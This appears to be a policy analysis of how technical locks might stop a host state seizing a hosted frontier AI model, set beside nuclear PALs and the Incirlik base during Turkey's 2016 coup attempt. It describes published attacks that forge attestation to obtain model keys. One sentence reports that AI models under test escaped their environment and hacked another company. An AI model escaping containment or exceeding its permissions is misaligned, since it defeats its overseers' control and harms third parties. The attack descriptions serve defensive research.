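### A host with its own weapons experts

People close to the American programme have been very confident in the newer locks. In their 1987 history of PALs, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief that even someone with a stolen weapon, its drawings and the skills of an American weapons laboratory could not set it off without the code. That belief applied to the locks that disable the weapon, not to the mechanical ones still used in Europe at the time. Admiral Gerald Miller was more cautious, telling Congress in 1976 that the locks were a way to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised explosion.

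Outsiders cannot easily check either view because the technical details remain highly classified. But the United States has offered lock designs to other nuclear powers to help them protect their own weapons. This suggests it does not expect the locks to fail as soon as another country learns how they work.

Even if a lock permanently stops a host from using a bomb as built, the bomb's plutonium or highly enriched uranium can remain usable. Producing this material is usually the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, so a government that seized a bomb would have overcome a major obstacle to building its own.

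How long a host would need to reuse the material depends on its preparations. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections on the assumption that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in about seven to ten days. That estimate applies only if the necessary facilities are ready, and it excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble a weapon. None of the five countries that host American bombs is known to have such facilities. Germany and the Netherlands have experienced nuclear engineers and enrich uranium for power stations, but designing and building a weapon requires other skills. For these hosts, a delay of many months or even years seems more likely than one of a few weeks.

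A host that had secretly built a workshop and designed a weapon in advance could be much faster, so even a perfect lock might give the United States little extra time. But American intelligence could discover these preparations, and if it did so early enough, the United States could remove the bombs before the host was ready. Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads and a large missile industry, is a better example than any NATO host of a country that might have had the skills to get control of foreign weapons.

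The locks would probably stop most small groups but only delay a government. For a host with no weapons programme, that delay could be long enough to make seizing a bomb pointless, especially if the bomb disabled itself. A host that had prepared well might be able to ignore the lock.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the results of American weapons laboratories' attempts to defeat their own locks. Without revealing any methods, the government could publish how long an expert team worked on each type of lock and how often it ruined the weapon. If teams with full drawings failed every time, Stein and Feaver's account would be much more convincing. If they succeeded within a few weeks, the locks would offer little protection against a capable host unless the United States could respond just as quickly.

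It would be just as important to estimate how long each host would need to build a new weapon from the material in a seized one. This may be quicker than bypassing the lock, and a better lock would not slow it down.

The other missing number is the American response time. The United States could measure part of it by timing how long a squadron takes to load a base's bombs onto aircraft without the host's help, or to disable them in place. No exercise could reliably show how long a president would wait before using force against an ally.

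## Could technical locks stop a host from taking an AI model?

A permissive action link secures a bomb that sits in a vault, but a lock on a hosted model has to work while the model is in use. An owner could choose from six main kinds of lock. Some are already on sale, but nobody has shown publicly that any of them would stop a government that controls the building and can take the machines apart.

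| Lock | Closest nuclear equivalent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | The code that opens a PAL | In everyday use |
| Confidential computing | None | On sale for AI chips |
| Enclosures that erase keys after tampering | PALs that disable the bomb | On sale for small devices, proposed for AI chips |
| Expiring licences and kill switches | The American power to withhold a bomb's release | Ordinary versions in use, versions that could resist a host only proposed |
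| Limits on outgoing data | Fences and guards | Ordinary versions in use |
| Splitting the model between countries | Holding back an essential part of a warhead | Research prototypes |

### Encrypting the stored weights

An owner could send encrypted weights abroad and keep the key at home, or split the key among several governments through threshold encryption. A host that seized only the drives could not read the weights.

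A host could not feasibly guess the key. A key of 256 bits, a common length, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If a trillion computers each tried a trillion keys a second, they would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. A PAL has far fewer possible codes, so it has to limit wrong guesses. To decrypt the model, the host would have to steal the key or find a flaw in the encryption method.

A host would also gain less from seizing a locked model than a locked bomb, because it could reuse the bomb's plutonium or uranium but nothing in the encrypted weights.

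This makes encryption a very good lock for a reserve copy that nobody is running. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that companies have for years encrypted data stored on disks and data sent across networks, but that this protection disappears once a model starts to process the data. The weights also lose this protection when the model runs. To produce each token, the chips multiply the weights by numbers that represent the user's text, and they need the unencrypted weights to get the right answer. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing arithmetic on data that stays encrypted, but it is far too slow for a frontier model.

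The weights must therefore be readable somewhere, at least inside the chips, whenever the model runs. All the other locks are meant to make up for this weakness.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to prevent the host from reading the model's weights while the model runs. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the protected part of its memory, using keys that the machine's operators never receive. It also signs a record of the software it has loaded, so the model's owner can check the machine remotely before trusting it.

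NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how an owner could use these features to run a model on someone else's computers:

1. The owner delivers the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The host's machine sets up a protected area of memory and loads the software into it.
3. The main processor and the AI chips produce signed evidence of what they are and what they are running.
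4. The key server has this evidence checked against a list of approved hardware and software.
5. If the evidence matches, the server sends the key into the protected area, where the machine decrypts the weights.

The host's technicians can then keep the machine running but cannot read the weights with the usual administrative tools. PALs offer no similar protection, because once someone enters the code, the bomb is unlocked for whoever has it.

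Confidential computing slows AI models only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on Nvidia B200 chips with the protection on and off. It slowed well-configured systems by about 1–3%, although poor settings could increase the slowdown to 30–40%. Training on eight chips was 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured speed, not security.

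Older chips leave more of the model exposed. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own fast memory or its direct links to other H100s, while the next generation encrypts both. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that puts a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors inside one protected area. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes and needs perhaps 7 to 25 chips, so it would fit in one rack. The cloud company CoreWeave was offering these racks by 1 October 2026, according to Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026).

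Nvidia already sells this technology for an arrangement close to a hosted copy. On 21 October 2026 it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run their models on dedicated machines in other companies' data centres. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) lists Nebius and Nscale among the cloud companies that support Nvidia's confidential computing. Nebius is based in the Netherlands and Nscale in Britain, so an American developer could send a model to a European company without giving that company's staff an easy way to read it.

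Technical locks can stop a curious technician much more easily than a government. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from the system's protections. It also excludes side channels, which leak information through things like a machine's timing or power use. The company still has to trust whoever runs the site to keep the service available, since they can cut the power or block the network.

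### Physical attacks in 2025 and 2026

The exclusion of physical attacks matters a great deal because Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated the protections on recent Intel and AMD server processors with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. They also extracted secret keys from machines with the highest trust rating. Intel's system uses these keys to authenticate its evidence, so the researchers could then produce false evidence for a machine with no protection.

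The attack also undermined Nvidia's protection, without the researchers having to break into an Nvidia chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's system relies on the same security assumptions as the Intel or AMD system around it. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check with evidence from a different computer while running AI programs without protection.

At the fourth step of the procedure above, a host could trick an owner that relied on such evidence. The key server would approve an unprotected machine, and the host would get both the key and the weights. No published attack has taken a frontier model this way, but the researchers' targets included a program for chatting with a language model.

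Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now accept only processors they have listed in advance, or check that a machine is in a secure data centre. A list would help a model's owner because the host would have to attack a listed machine instead of one it had bought for the purpose. A location check would be almost useless because the host controls the data centre.

Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel took the same position on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Those attacks worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus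 Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors, so owners would have to wait for new ones.

AMD has been inconsistent about other physical attacks. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD declined to fix a weakness that researchers from Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck had reported. But AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different physical attack that the company also considered out of scope. Makers can evidently fix some of these problems, but an owner has no guarantee that they will.

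Researchers have also found attacks that need no physical access, the kind confidential computing is supposed to prevent. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 flaw in AMD's protection that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation evidence. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes fixes for what appears to be the same flaw. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded to a finding that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from protected machines, and argued that programmers could prevent this by following its guidance.

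A host might even use the model to look for such flaws, and some frontier models are already good at this. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. A host with ordinary access to the model could ask it to examine the type of software that protects its weights, although the owner might detect or block such requests.

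Vera Rubin NVL72 uses Nvidia's own main processors, so the Intel and AMD results do not show whether it is more secure. Nvidia also sells smaller Rubin systems with the type of processor that Intel and AMD make. A state laboratory would have far more money and better equipment than the researchers who found these weaknesses, and no reason to disclose what it found.

### Enclosures that erase the key

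An owner could guard against physical attacks by keeping the key in an enclosure that erases it when someone opens the enclosure. Banks already keep important keys in hardware security modules, small devices that can have sensors all around them. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the module wipes its memory, much like the PALs that disable a bomb when someone tampers with it.

Erasing a key by mistake would harm the owner much less than disabling a bomb by mistake. A disabled bomb has to go back to a factory, which is expensive and could leave a base short of weapons in a crisis. After a false alarm in a data centre, the owner could inspect the machine and load the model again from another copy. The owner could therefore use much more sensitive sensors.

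But a bank's module is small and uses little power, while a rack of 72 modern AI chips can use more than 100 kilowatts. The rack needs openings for coolant pipes and for technicians to replace broken parts, and an attacker could start from any of them. The owner could seal the rack and leave broken chips inside. If 1% of the working chips failed each month, about 8 of the 72 would be out of use after a year, and a 2-terabyte model would still fit on the rest.

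No company is known to sell a tamper-proof enclosure for a whole rack of AI chips. Another option is to protect each chip separately, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposed a tamper-proof security processor for this. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse still treated controls built into AI chips as something for a future project to explore.

A host would also find it easier to practise on AI hardware than on bombs. Belgium has perhaps 10–15 American bombs on its soil, it cannot buy spares, and the details of the locks are secret. AI servers are commercial products, so a government could buy identical ones, ruin as many as it needed while learning to defeat the enclosure, and touch the owner's machines only when it was confident of success. An owner could make this harder by using a secret design that it never sold, but then outside researchers could not check the design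 for flaws.

### Licences that expire and kill switches

A chip with an expiring licence would run only while it had valid permission from the owner. The owner would sign a short message that named the chip and allowed it to run for a set time or amount of computation. A secure part of the chip would check the signature and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. The chip would need a clock or counter that the host could not turn back.

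A machine with a kill switch runs until it receives an order to stop. If a host cut the cables to the data centre, the order would never arrive and the machine would keep running. Licences would still work, because the chips need new ones to keep running and could not receive them with the cables cut.

The best length for a licence depends on whether the owner worries more about seizure or accidental shutdown. With a 30-day licence, a host that seized the chips just after a renewal could use them for a month. A one-hour licence would cut this to an hour, but a broken undersea cable could then shut down the service in a country that had done nothing wrong.

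Stopping the chips would not protect the weights by itself, because a host that had already copied them in readable form could run them on a few dozen unlicensed chips. The owner would do better to tie the licence to the encryption key, so that when the licence expired, the machine would erase both the key and the readable weights in its memory. A host would then have to break the chip's security before the licence ran out.

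Expiring licences would give a model's owner more lasting control than a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear bomb, gives the United States. The United States decides whether to release a bomb, but it cannot remotely relock the bomb once a crew has both it and the code. If a model's licence expired every hour, its owner could effectively decide each hour whether the copy should keep running.

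Many allies want their own copy in order to escape this sort of control. If a European copy had depended on hourly licences in June 2026, the US Commerce Department could have stopped it by ordering Anthropic not to renew them. A joint project could require several governments to approve licences together, but a large enough group of them could then shut down any member's copy.

The owner would also have to protect the key that signs the licences. Someone who stole it could keep seized chips running indefinitely, and someone who prevented the owner from using it could shut down every site at once. Software companies already sell expiring licences and data centre operators can switch servers off remotely, but a lock that would work against someone with full physical control of the chips is still only a proposal.

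### Copying a model in 27 minutes

The trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy it in about 27 minutes.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 63 kilobytes a second | About a year |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | Under 3 minutes |

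RAND argued in 2024 that the large size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The owner can exploit this by limiting how much data leaves the site. Text takes up little space, so even a limit of 63 kilobytes a second would allow about 16,000 tokens a second. If each user received 50 tokens a second, the site could serve about 300 people at once, but a thief would need a year to copy the weights.

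A host could still carry the drives out, so the limit would mainly protect against secret theft over the network. It would force the host to send people into the server room, where cameras or the owner's staff might notice them. The limit is closer to the fence around a nuclear weapons vault than to a PAL. Ordinary network equipment can limit traffic, but the owner would need a device that the host's administrators could not reconfigure.

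A PAL gives governments time to respond, but a lock on a model has to do more because models can be copied so quickly. Once a host can read a model's weights, it may need less than half an hour to copy them, and no government could agree on a response in that time. The response therefore has to be automatic and erase the weights or the key before copying begins.

Delay can still help in another way, because free models catch up with a stolen one in roughly four to ten months. A lock that held for a year would leave the host with a model no better than one it could download. If *D* is the time the host needs to read the weights and *T* is the time free models need to catch up, the lock removes most of the reward for seizing the model when

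*D* > *T*.

The owner would not have to recover the model or punish the host. But a host that had practised on the same hardware might reduce *D* from a year to a few hours.

### Splitting a model across the Atlantic

An owner could avoid giving the host a complete set of weights by placing some of the model's layers in another country. The first site would run each token through its layers and send the result to the second, which would run the remaining layers and return the finished token. This resembles the American custodian's practice of holding back an essential part of a slower weapon's warhead. It also resembles a dual-key arrangement, because either side could stop the model.

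The main cost is speed. Suppose a signal takes 90 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return. The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, so a single conversation gets at most

1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11 tokens a second,

even if the computing takes no time. Three English words take about four tokens, so this is roughly eight words a second, which is faster than most people read. It would be a greater problem for an AI agent working on a long task. An agent that had to write 100,000 tokens would need about two and a half hours, compared with 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second.

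Better equipment could help only a little. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between London and New York would take about 56 milliseconds even on a perfectly direct cable, allowing 18 tokens a second. A small model could also predict several tokens ahead for the split model to check together. If the split model accepted an average of three tokens per round trip, the original 11 tokens a second would become 33.

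The delay need not reduce total output, because each site could process other conversations while it waited. A thousand conversations at 11 tokens a second each would produce 11,000 tokens a second. However, the first site would have to send much more data than text alone. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 passes 16,384 numbers from one layer to the next for each token, or about 33 kilobytes at two bytes each. A limit of 63 kilobytes a second on that site's outgoing data would allow fewer than two tokens a second for all users combined. An owner could not easily combine splitting the model with such a limit at the site with the earlier layers.

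A host that seized its half would not have a working model, but it might be able to train a replacement for the missing layers. Martic and colleagues tested this possibility on smaller networks. The host might get useful training data from normal service by recording what its layers sent out and what came back. At 11,000 tokens a second, it would collect about 950 million examples a day. Keeping the final layers at home and sending only finished text abroad would give the host less to learn from.

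A split model does not meet the definition of a hosted copy, since neither site has all the weights. It also would not give an ally independence, because the model would stop if the other country disconnected its half. Researchers have run free models across volunteers' computers in different places, but no government or company is known to serve a frontier model split between countries.

### Whether several locks are better than one

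An owner would probably combine several locks. It could encrypt the stored weights, run them with confidential computing on approved machines, renew the licences every few hours and put sensors around the chips. If three of these locks each had an independent 20% chance of failing, the host would have a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of defeating all three.

But the locks would not fail independently. The same secure part of a chip might hold the encryption key, sign the evidence about the software and check the licence. A host that broke into it could defeat all three locks at once, so the real risk might be close to 20%. A fourth lock that depended on the same part would hardly help. An enclosure from a different manufacturer, or the owner's own guards in the server room, would help more because a flaw in the chip would not disable them.

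### What test would show that the locks resist a state

Published attacks show that a small team with $1,000 can break some locks. A lock with no published break could still fail against a government, since capable attackers may not have tried to break it or may not have published their results.

A better test would give complete racks, running a worthless model, to an organisation with a state's resources, such as the US National Security Agency or a nuclear weapons laboratory. The team would have the manuals, full control of the building and as many spare machines as it wanted. It would practise on the spares for a year, as a host could, and then try to take readable weights from machines it had not touched. As with the locks on bombs, the owner could publish the results, including whether the keys erased themselves in time, without publishing the methods.

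For a frontier model in 2026, the locks would work well if the team's final attempts to get the weights regularly took more than ten months, because the stolen model would by then have lost most of its advantage. If the team could get them within a few hours, the locks would offer little protection against a well-prepared host.

Even if 20 independent attempts to defeat the locks all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. The owner would also have to repeat the test for each new generation of chips, because new designs can introduce new flaws. It might do best to invite experts from several member states, since allies would have reason to doubt a test that only American agencies had run.

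## Incirlik air base during the 2016 coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. About 50 American nuclear bombs were in vaults at Incirlik, in southern Turkey, and the Turkish general in charge of the base was helping the plotters. The United States came close to seeing the collapse of a host government's authority, which an owner cannot rehearse, although it can test its locks in a laboratory.

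Incirlik is a Turkish Air Force installation that the 10th Tanker Base Command runs in partnership with an American wing (Sikorski, 2014, *39th ABW leadership greets new 10th Tanker Base commander*). Brigadier General Bekir Ercan Van took over the command in October 2014. More than 2,000 Americans were at the base in July 2016, many of them supporting air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria and Iraq.

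### The night of 15 July

Much of what is known about the Turkish side comes from prosecutors and so presents the case against the officers. Two Hürriyet Daily News articles, *July 15 and İncirlik Air Base (1)* and *A sleepy general on the night of the coup*, draw on the indictment and testimony. They give different times for the first take-offs, but the earlier time fits a Defence Ministry radar record, reported by Daily Sabah (2017), that shows one of the aircraft in the air at 9:53 p.m.

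| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Selected tanker crews learn that they will fly that night or the next day |
| 7:05 p.m. | The chief of the general staff, General Hulusi Akar, bans all military take-offs |
| 9:19 p.m. | Rebel special forces enter the general staff's headquarters in Ankara |
| 9:43 and 9:47 p.m. | Two tankers leave Incirlik, the first aircraft to take off for the coup |
| 1:10 a.m. | Two F-16 fighters leave Incirlik on orders from the plotters' headquarters at Akinci air base |
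| 3:14–5:01 a.m. | The two tankers refuel rebel F-16s eight times |
| 4:00 a.m. | A third tanker takes off |
| About 6 a.m. | The first two tankers land, and Van tells their crews what to say if they have to testify |
| 9:34 a.m. | The third tanker's pilot tells Akinci that loyal controllers have Incirlik under control and want him to land |
| About 11 a.m. | The third tanker lands and police detain its crew |

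The F-16s from Akinci bombed eight institutions in the capital and killed 70 people. Officers at the air operations centre in Eskişehir, which controls Turkish airspace, repeatedly told the tankers to land, but Van told the crews to ignore the orders. The provincial governor could not reach him by telephone. According to the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, Van also failed to pass on an order for F-16s at Incirlik to take off against the rebels.

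Van denied supporting the coup and said the tankers were meant for jets that were going to stop it. He told the prosecutor that he had received the order by telephone but had been too sleepy to remember who gave it. Timeturk's *Turkey: July 15 coup plotter gets 3,900+ years* (2020) reported that a court gave him 79 aggravated life sentences in November 2020.

### How the Americans got through the week

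*Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) combines accounts that American officers gave to the Washington Post and the New York Times. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group at the base, heard about the coup when a subordinate told him to turn on the television. Some of his aircraft were still over Turkey, Iraq and Syria when the base lost outside power, including power to the control tower that would guide them back. Generators soon restored the tower's power. By daybreak the base was on full alert, and the American security squadron was staffing every section around the clock, according to *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* (Nieves Camacho, 2016).

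On 16 July Turkey closed its airspace to military aircraft, which stopped American flights from Incirlik, the Pentagon confirmed (*Turkey Cuts Power to Incirlik Air Base, Suspends Military Flights*, 2016). A US consular official said that pro-government forces had cut the power and were letting nobody on or off the base, according to Massis Post. The Turkish president's office said the security measures were meant to prevent more violence, Fortune (2016) reported. This is plausible, since rebel aircraft had been using the base all night, but the measures affected the Americans as much as the rebels. For about a day, the United States could not have flown the bombs out without defying the government that was putting down the coup.

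Flights resumed on 17 July, although Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flight Operations Resume at Incirlik, Diyarbakir* (2016) describes them as "intermittent" for several days. U.S. European Command's *Power restored at Incirlik Air Base* (2016) dates the base's power outage from 16 to 22 July. Some US Air Force articles call it an eight-day outage, perhaps because they count every calendar day from the 15th, but they also say power returned after six days.

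The base had too little reserve fuel to run everything. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage*, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said airmen had to sleep on cots in their workplaces, the only buildings with air conditioning. Fuel crews told Rumbaugh (2016), in *39th LRS fuels mission*, that after two days of constant deliveries to the generators, they began to worry about how much fuel was left in the storage tanks. A C-5M transport then brought about 5,500 gallons, enough to run a one-megawatt diesel generator at full load for a little over three days, at roughly 70 gallons an hour.

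Rumbaugh reports in *39th CS keeps comm channels open* (2016) that airmen found faulty generators at a few of the relay stations that carried the base's telephone and computer traffic, and that one station had no generator.

It is unclear why the outage lasted so long after the coup failed. Turkey accused the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who lived in Pennsylvania, of organising the coup and demanded his extradition. Erdoğan also accused the American general in charge of Middle East operations of taking sides. Turkey may have kept the power off to put pressure on Washington, but no public evidence confirms it. By 19 July American officials were making contingency plans to move operations elsewhere, according to Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base*.

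As the coup collapsed, Van asked American officers for asylum. They refused, according to the New York Times, as cited in Daily Sabah's *US rejects asylum to Incirlik base commander detained for complicity* (2016). Sisk adds that they reportedly told him Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. Turkish police then arrested him. Sheltering him would probably have convinced many of Erdoğan's supporters that the United States was behind the coup, while they controlled the roads, the power and the airspace around the bombs. The police returned several times to arrest other Turkish personnel but never questioned Americans or searched American buildings.

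### What protected the bombs

The bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists examined satellite images of the base for *Urgent: Move US Nuclear Weapons Out Of Turkey* (2019). Twenty-one of the 25 shelters built with vaults were inside a security perimeter that appeared in 2015. Their vaults could hold up to 84 bombs, but he thought most held about two.

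The perimeter enclosed an area about a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide, with double fences, motion detectors and lights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016). An American guard unit patrolled it with dogs. Kristensen told the newspaper that about 130 people worked full time defending the weapons. Spread along the fence, they would have stood about 30 metres apart if all were on duty at once, or about 90 metres apart if they worked in three shifts, although other American troops could have joined them.

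Anyone who got past the guards would still have had to remove a bomb almost 12 feet long from its vault, get it off the base, and then defeat its permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that prevents unauthorized arming.

Public accounts differ on who controlled the fences. Lunn wrote in *Warning Bells Around Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Europe* that at such bases the host is responsible for perimeter security and access to the storage sites, while the US Air Force keeps custody of the weapons. Amy Woolf wrote in a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, that American forces are responsible for security at the shelters. Both may be right if Turkish troops guarded the outer fence and Americans guarded the inner ones. In that case, an intruder would first have met troops under Van's command.

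### No known attempt to reach the vaults

No public evidence shows that anyone tried to reach the bombs. A spokesman for US European Command said American assets in Turkey were fully under control and there had been "no attempt to challenge that status", according to the military aviation website Fighter Sweep. James said relations with the Turkish troops on the base had not been a problem on the night of the coup. Both had an interest in reassuring people, but the Turkish government had a strong reason to publicise any attempt by the plotters to steal nuclear weapons, and the published accounts of the prosecutors' case do not mention one.

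Yeni Şafak came closest to an allegation when it reported that Van had tried to impress civilian supporters before the coup attempt by showing them hangars, arsenals and "secret" places. The newspaper does not mention the American vaults or prove the story. Citing only one unnamed suspect, it also alleges that Van's foreign visitors included intelligence officers from four countries who discussed bringing in armed militias.

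The plotters had little reason to want the bombs that night. They needed to capture President Erdoğan and the military leadership within hours, and bombs they could not unlock would not have helped. An attack on the American guards would also have brought the United States into the fight on Erdoğan's side.

The bombs' safety on 15 July is weak evidence about the guards and locks, since nobody seems to have tested them. It is also only one case. Even if half of all such coups led to an attack on the vaults, any one coup would have an even chance of passing without an attack.

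### Were the bombs secure?

Woolf reported that most experts thought the bombs were generally secure from unauthorised use and that American forces would probably defeat most attempts to reach them. She acknowledged that the fences, vaults and locks were designed to delay intruders until help arrived. Someone with inside help might eventually get a bomb and disable its lock, but American and NATO forces would meanwhile be using every necessary means to recover it. She judged the chance of success extremely low.

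*B61 Life Extension Program* (Blechman and Heeley, 2016) called it an "unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control of the weapons in a long civil conflict. Turkey was only part of the case made by Blechman and Heeley, of the Stimson Center, a security research institute. They wanted all such bombs out of Europe and also objected to the cost of the new version.

The two assessments are compatible because they consider different dangers. Woolf's reasoning works well for a short crisis in which plotters attack the vaults while the government still holds most of the country. The government would probably reopen its airspace to American reinforcements, since both would be fighting the same people. In a long civil war, it might be that neither side could guarantee a safe flight, and 130 guards on generator power could be cut off for weeks. In July 2016, fuel ran short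 after a few days even though nobody was shooting at the deliveries.

Steve Andreasen, who worked on defence policy and arms control at the White House from 1993 to 2001, raised two other possibilities in an opinion article for the Los Angeles Times, *Let's Get Our Nuclear Weapons Out of Turkey*. Van could have ordered the Turkish troops around the base to turn their guns on the American guards, or a crowd could have overrun the base, as Iranians did the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. Protesters did march on Incirlik in late July 2016 to demand its closure, but they did not take it over.

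Erdoğan's government could also have become a threat. Rofer noted that parts of it initially blamed the United States for the coup attempt. Government troops would have had more time than the plotters, and they had already shown that they could isolate the base. But the government would have had to attack its most powerful ally while still arresting its own generals.

Experts also disagreed about what a thief could do with a bomb. Wesley Clark, a former NATO supreme commander, told the Los Angeles Times that a captured bomb would be like "a block of concrete" because of its electronic locks. Robert Peurifoy, who had designed the first such controls on weapons in Europe, thought the locks might only delay a terrorist. He said that if the United States lost custody, it should expect a nuclear explosion before too long. Whether a brief loss of custody is tolerable or an immediate emergency depends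 on which of them is right.

### Stein's worry about a Russian first strike

Aaron Stein, a Turkey analyst at the Atlantic Council, thought people were worrying about the wrong danger. In *Nuclear Weapons in Turkey are Destabilizing*, Stein (2016) points out that the United States would have to fly in a squadron to collect the bombs in a crisis. Russia would see the squadron arrive and might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Russia could then strike the base first, with missiles that would reach it in minutes.

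After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in late 2015, a dozen American F-15s flew to Incirlik to help the Turks patrol their border. The F-15 can carry the B61 bomb, so in a worse crisis Russia could have mistaken such a visit for preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the United States did not intend to use the bombs.

Stein's argument would apply even if Turkey were perfectly stable. Keeping bombs and aircraft apart makes a seized bomb harder for the host to use, but his argument shows that it also forces the owner to do something alarming before it can use the bomb. Stein would have moved the bombs to European bases that already had suitable aircraft, and would have offered Turkey more conventional support, such as missile defences.

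### The bombs since 2016

Rumours that the United States had removed the bombs began soon after the coup attempt. Some were disinformation, including a story that the bombs had gone to Romania. Kristensen rejected all the rumours in 2019, when American officials confirmed to reporters that nuclear weapons were still at Incirlik.

That confirmation came in October 2019, after Turkey had invaded northern Syria. The New York Times reported that over a weekend officials had quietly reviewed plans to evacuate the bombs, and one senior official called them "essentially Erdogan's hostages". Kristensen had heard of several earlier reviews since the coup. Satellite images from December 2017 and March 2019 show a C-17 transport beside the storage area, with armoured vehicles, guards and trucks around it. The crews were either moving weapons or practising. The Air Force had also sent an extra security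 squadron from Aviano in Italy because of what one Air Force source described as regional turmoil and government instability.

Estimates of the number of bombs then fell sharply:

| Year | Estimated bombs at Incirlik | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 90 | Kristensen |
| 2019 | About 50 | Kristensen |
| 2021 | About 20 | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |
| 2023 | 20–30 | Kristensen and colleagues |

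The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2021) concluded that the number of US nuclear bombs at Incirlik appeared to have fallen from as many as 50, and that a single C-17 transport aircraft could probably fly out all the remaining bombs. The US government has not confirmed any reduction, so the estimates may have fallen partly because information improved. NTI, a research organisation on nuclear and biological threats, gives an estimate of 20 but mentions unconfirmed reports that the United States removed all the bombs after the coup attempt.

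In their survey for January 2026, Kristensen and Korda still list Turkey as one of the five NATO hosts. If they are right, American crews have probably flown the old bombs out and new B61-12s in since the coup attempt. Kristensen warned in 2019 that sending the new bombs to Incirlik would amount to a new commitment to keep nuclear weapons there.

### Why the United States did not simply take them home

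The official who called the bombs hostages thought flying them out would mark the effective end of the Turkish-American alliance. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, similarly argued in 2016 that if the United States declared Turkey too unstable to host nuclear weapons, people would ask whether it was trustworthy enough to belong to NATO.

The United States also wanted to keep using Incirlik against the Islamic State group. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited Turkey about two weeks after the coup attempt, mainly to obtain assurances that American forces could do so. Suddenly withdrawing the bombs might have put that access at risk, and the United States would have needed Turkish cooperation for the withdrawal itself.

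Woolf noted that moving the bombs to another NATO country would have required that country's approval. Kristensen counted 96 empty places in active vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but he expected public opposition to prevent their use. He thought the bombs would more likely return to the United States. Some officials feared that such a withdrawal would lead the remaining hosts to question their own role. Kristensen replied that this had not happened when the United States withdrew its bombs from Greece in 2001 or from England about five years later.

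Those withdrawals took place in calmer times. In a crisis, a host is more likely to take a withdrawal as an insult, so removing the bombs does the most political damage when they are in the most danger. The United States could have removed the bombs from Turkey more easily in 2010 than in 2016, but it had less reason to in 2010. If it did remove about 30 between 2019 and 2021, it avoided an open break with Turkey, perhaps because it did not announce the removal and left some bombs in place.

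To test whether habit was keeping the bombs at Incirlik, Kristensen asked whether the Pentagon would agree to a request to send them there if none were already in Turkey. He doubted that it would. An owner that has not yet sent a model abroad is in an easier position, because it can refuse a host without having to take anything away.

### A divided host

Control of a host state can be split between rival forces, so the decision whether to seize what it is guarding may not rest with a single government. On 15 July 2016, the plotters had the base commander on their side and controlled the tanker aircraft and some of the fighter jets, while loyal forces controlled the electricity and were regaining control of the airspace. Neither side appears to have wanted the bombs, but their actions left the Americans on generator power beside a Turkish command that was taking part in a coup.

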